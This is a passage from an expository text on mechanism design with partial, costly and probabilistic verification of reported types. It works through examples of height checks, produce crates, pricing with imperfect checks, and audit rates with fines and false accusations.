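Suppose the ride is worth £8 to the 110 cm child and £6 to each of the others. The park could admit everyone who measures at least 115 cm and pay £8 to any child who measures 110 cm. The 110 cm child then has no reason to wear thick shoes, and the others cannot claim the money because shoes cannot make them shorter. But the park has to pay every child it turns away.

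If children can also slouch, this no longer works. The 115 cm child would rather pose as 110 cm and take £8 than have a ride worth £6. A payment of £6 or less would prevent this, but would not keep the smallest child honest. Charging for the ride does not help either, because only the difference between the two children's payments matters. Requiring 120 cm still gets the right children on the ride, though the 115 cm child has to wear thick shoes to meet the requirement.

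Slouching causes trouble because it creates a loop of possible lies. If the designer pays one type more to keep it honest, the designer may also have to pay more to everyone who can pose as that type, and so on. This process ends if there is no loop, but a loop can bring it back to the first type and cancel the original payment.

Vincenzo Auletta and colleagues proposed a test for when the revelation principle holds with payments. It applied the nested range condition to a reduced version of the map of possible lies. Lan Yu found a mistake, which Auletta and colleagues acknowledged in *A response to "Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle"* (Auletta, Penna and colleagues, 2011). Yu's correct condition is that types that can reach one another through chains of lies must all be able to pass as exactly the same types. With slouching, the 110 cm and 115 cm children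 can pass as each other, but only the 115 cm child can pass as 120 cm, so the condition fails.

Auletta and colleagues remark that, with payments, even the nested range condition does not guarantee the revelation principle. This can be true only of their reduced version of the condition. The full condition is still sufficient, because the proof also works when each outcome includes a payment.

### Lies that cost something

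Many lies are possible but expensive. Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in an article with the same title as Kephart's thesis, extend these conditions to costly lies. In Kephart's example, Beth buys crates of produce from Pam and can judge them only by appearance. Pam can improve how a crate looks with dyes and scents, at these costs:

| True state | To look fresh | To look decent | To look rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
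| Fresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotten | 30 | 10 | 0 |

Pam gains 20 if Beth accepts a crate, and Beth wants to accept only fresh and decent produce. If Beth accepts every crate that doesn't look rotten, Pam spends 10 to disguise a rotten one and still comes out 10 ahead. If Beth accepts only crates that look fresh, Pam disguises decent crates as fresh but not rotten ones, because disguising a rotten crate as fresh would cost 30. Beth then gets the crates she wants, but Pam wastes 10 on dye for each decent one.

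If Beth can change the price, she can do better by paying 10 less for crates that look decent. Pam then gains nothing by making a rotten crate look decent, and making a decent crate look fresh costs as much as it earns. Pam can leave every crate as it is and make the same profit as before, and Beth saves the 10 that used to pay for dye. As in the price test with costs, the price difference is no larger than the cost of the lie.

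The revelation principle holds whenever a direct lie costs no more than the same lie told in stages. The produce example violates this condition because making a rotten crate look fresh costs 30 directly, while the steps from rotten to decent and from decent to fresh cost 10 each. Kephart shows that if payments can vary freely, violations matter only when they form part of a loop. If payments are fixed, the condition is stricter: whenever B can pass as C at a finite cost, passing as B must cost A at least as much as passing as C.

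Asking for all available evidence also works less well when evidence is costly to produce, because an honest person may choose not to take part rather than produce it all.

### Checks that catch some lies

*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) studies checks that catch a lie only some of the time. It describes a check by its authentication rate, α(b|a), the probability that a person of type a passes as type b. This rate depends on the test the designer chooses. For example, the smallest child can pass as 115 cm if staff ask for the 115 cm mark, but not if they ask for the 120 cm mark.

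They therefore work out when each type has a single test that distinguishes it best, whatever the designer wants to achieve. If honest people always pass, this requires

**α(c|a) ≥ α(c|b) × α(b|a)** for all types a, b and c.

Passing as c directly must be at least as likely as passing as b and then, independently, getting from b to c. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, this is the nested range condition.

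Probabilistic checks also let the designer use calculus. Suppose a seller can partly verify which market segment a buyer belongs to, and the segment determines the buyer's value v. A buyer who fails the check gets nothing and pays nothing. If a buyer understates its value by a small amount d, the seller catches the lie with probability λd, where λ measures how precise the check is. The lie lowers the price by P′(v)d, where P′(v) is the rate at which the price rises with value. But it also puts the buyer's honest gain of v − P(v) at risk. Small lies therefore do not pay if

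**P′(v) ≤ λ(v − P(v)).**

In the leading models of all-or-nothing checks, small lies always succeed, so the check has no effect on this comparison. Ball and Kattwinkel explain that either the check leaves the best mechanism unchanged, or the designer cannot find the best mechanism by looking only at small lies.

In their application, a seller has one item. Without checks, the best mechanism is a single price. With checks, the seller chooses a cutoff v*, charges a buyer at the cutoff its full value, and raises the price for higher values as fast as the inequality allows. If a buyer who understates its value by any amount d passes with probability e^(−λd), the price is

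**P(v) = v − (1 − e^(−λ(v − v*)))/λ.**

The table applies this to values spread evenly from 0 to 100 and an item that costs nothing to produce. A buyer who understates its value by 10 fails the check 18% of the time when λ = 0.02 and 39% when λ = 0.05.

| | No checks | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price at value 25 | No sale | No sale | 20.3 |
| Price at value 50 | 50 | 37.8 | 34.4 |
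| Price at value 75 | 50 | 48.0 | 56.3 |
| Price at value 100 | 50 | 63.9 | 80.4 |
| Share of buyers served | 50% | 64% | 80% |
| Average revenue per potential buyer | 25 | 29.6 | 35.9 |

At λ = 0.02, a buyer with value 100 gains 36.1 if it is honest. If it claims a value of 50, it gains only 22.9 on average, from a 37% chance of paying just 37.8. Even this imprecise check lets the seller charge high-value buyers more and serve more low-value ones. With perfect checks, the seller would charge each buyer its full value and earn 50 on average.

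### How often to audit

Ball and Kattwinkel assume that buyers can walk away after failing a check. A seller who could impose any punishment could deter lies with very little checking. Real fines have limits, so an auctioneer has to work out how much checking a given fine requires.

As an illustration, suppose a false claim lowers a bidder's price from P to P − D. The auctioneer catches the lie with probability q, takes the item back without charging for it and imposes a fine F. A bidder with value v gains v − P by being honest. By lying, it gains on average

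(1 − q)(v − P + D) − qF.

Honesty is at least as good if q ≥ D/(v − P + D + F). The temptation is greatest for a bidder with v = P, who gains nothing by being honest and so has no honest profit to lose. To deter every bidder, the auctioneer therefore needs

**q ≥ D/(D + F).**

If D is 20 and F is 80, the auctioneer must catch at least 20% of lies. A 10% chance of being caught would be enough to deter a bidder whose value is 100 above the honest price. Without a fine, the auctioneer would have to catch every lie to deter the bidder with v = P. The auctioneer only needs to check claims that lower the price, so the museum could skip checking anyone who says they are not a resident.

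Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, derive a formula of the same form for students who report their own scores in a home exam. Everyone is guaranteed a grade of at least γ if they are honest, and anyone caught lying gets −ξ. The examiner retests a student who claims a higher score t with probability

**(t − γ)/(t + ξ).**

Here a successful lie raises the grade by t − γ, and getting caught lowers it by γ + ξ compared with the guaranteed grade. These amounts correspond to D and F. The guarantee makes some grades too generous, but it reduces the number of retests. Meir and colleagues prove that no mechanism that keeps students honest and never punishes honest ones can improve on this trade-off.

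For the 2013 American tax brackets, the formula implies that the government could keep everyone honest by auditing 30% of people, if cheats lost their entire income. Capping the top tax rate at 25% would reduce the share audited to 14.6% and lower the average person's tax rate by 0.3 percentage points.

False accusations make deterrence harder, because honest bidders also risk losing the item and paying the fine. Suppose the auctioneer wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders, about the rate at which the location test with 450 observers rejected honest participants. With a fine of 80, an honest bidder breaks even only if its value is at least 4.2 above the price, since 5% × 80 = 95% × 4.2. Bidders with lower values would rather stay out than bid honestly. This has the same effect as raising the honest price by 4.2, so a lie is now worth 24.2 instead of 20, and the auctioneer has to catch 24.2/(24.2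 + 80) = 23.2% of lies to deter lying.

| Fine | Share of lies to catch, no false accusations | Share of lies to catch, 5% of honest bidders flagged | How far an honest bidder's value must exceed the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 80 | 20% | 23.2% | 4.2 |
| 180 | 10% | 14.1% | 9.5 |
| 980 | 2% | 6.8% | 51.6 |

The last two columns apply when the auctioneer wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders. A higher fine still reduces the share of lies the auctioneer has to catch, but never below 5%, and the higher fine drives away more honest bidders.

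False accusations do less damage if they can happen only in an audit. If the auctioneer audits bidders at random, catches every liar it audits and wrongly accuses one in twenty of the honest bidders it audits, it must audit 20.7% of bidders when the fine is 80. Without false accusations, it would have to audit 20%.
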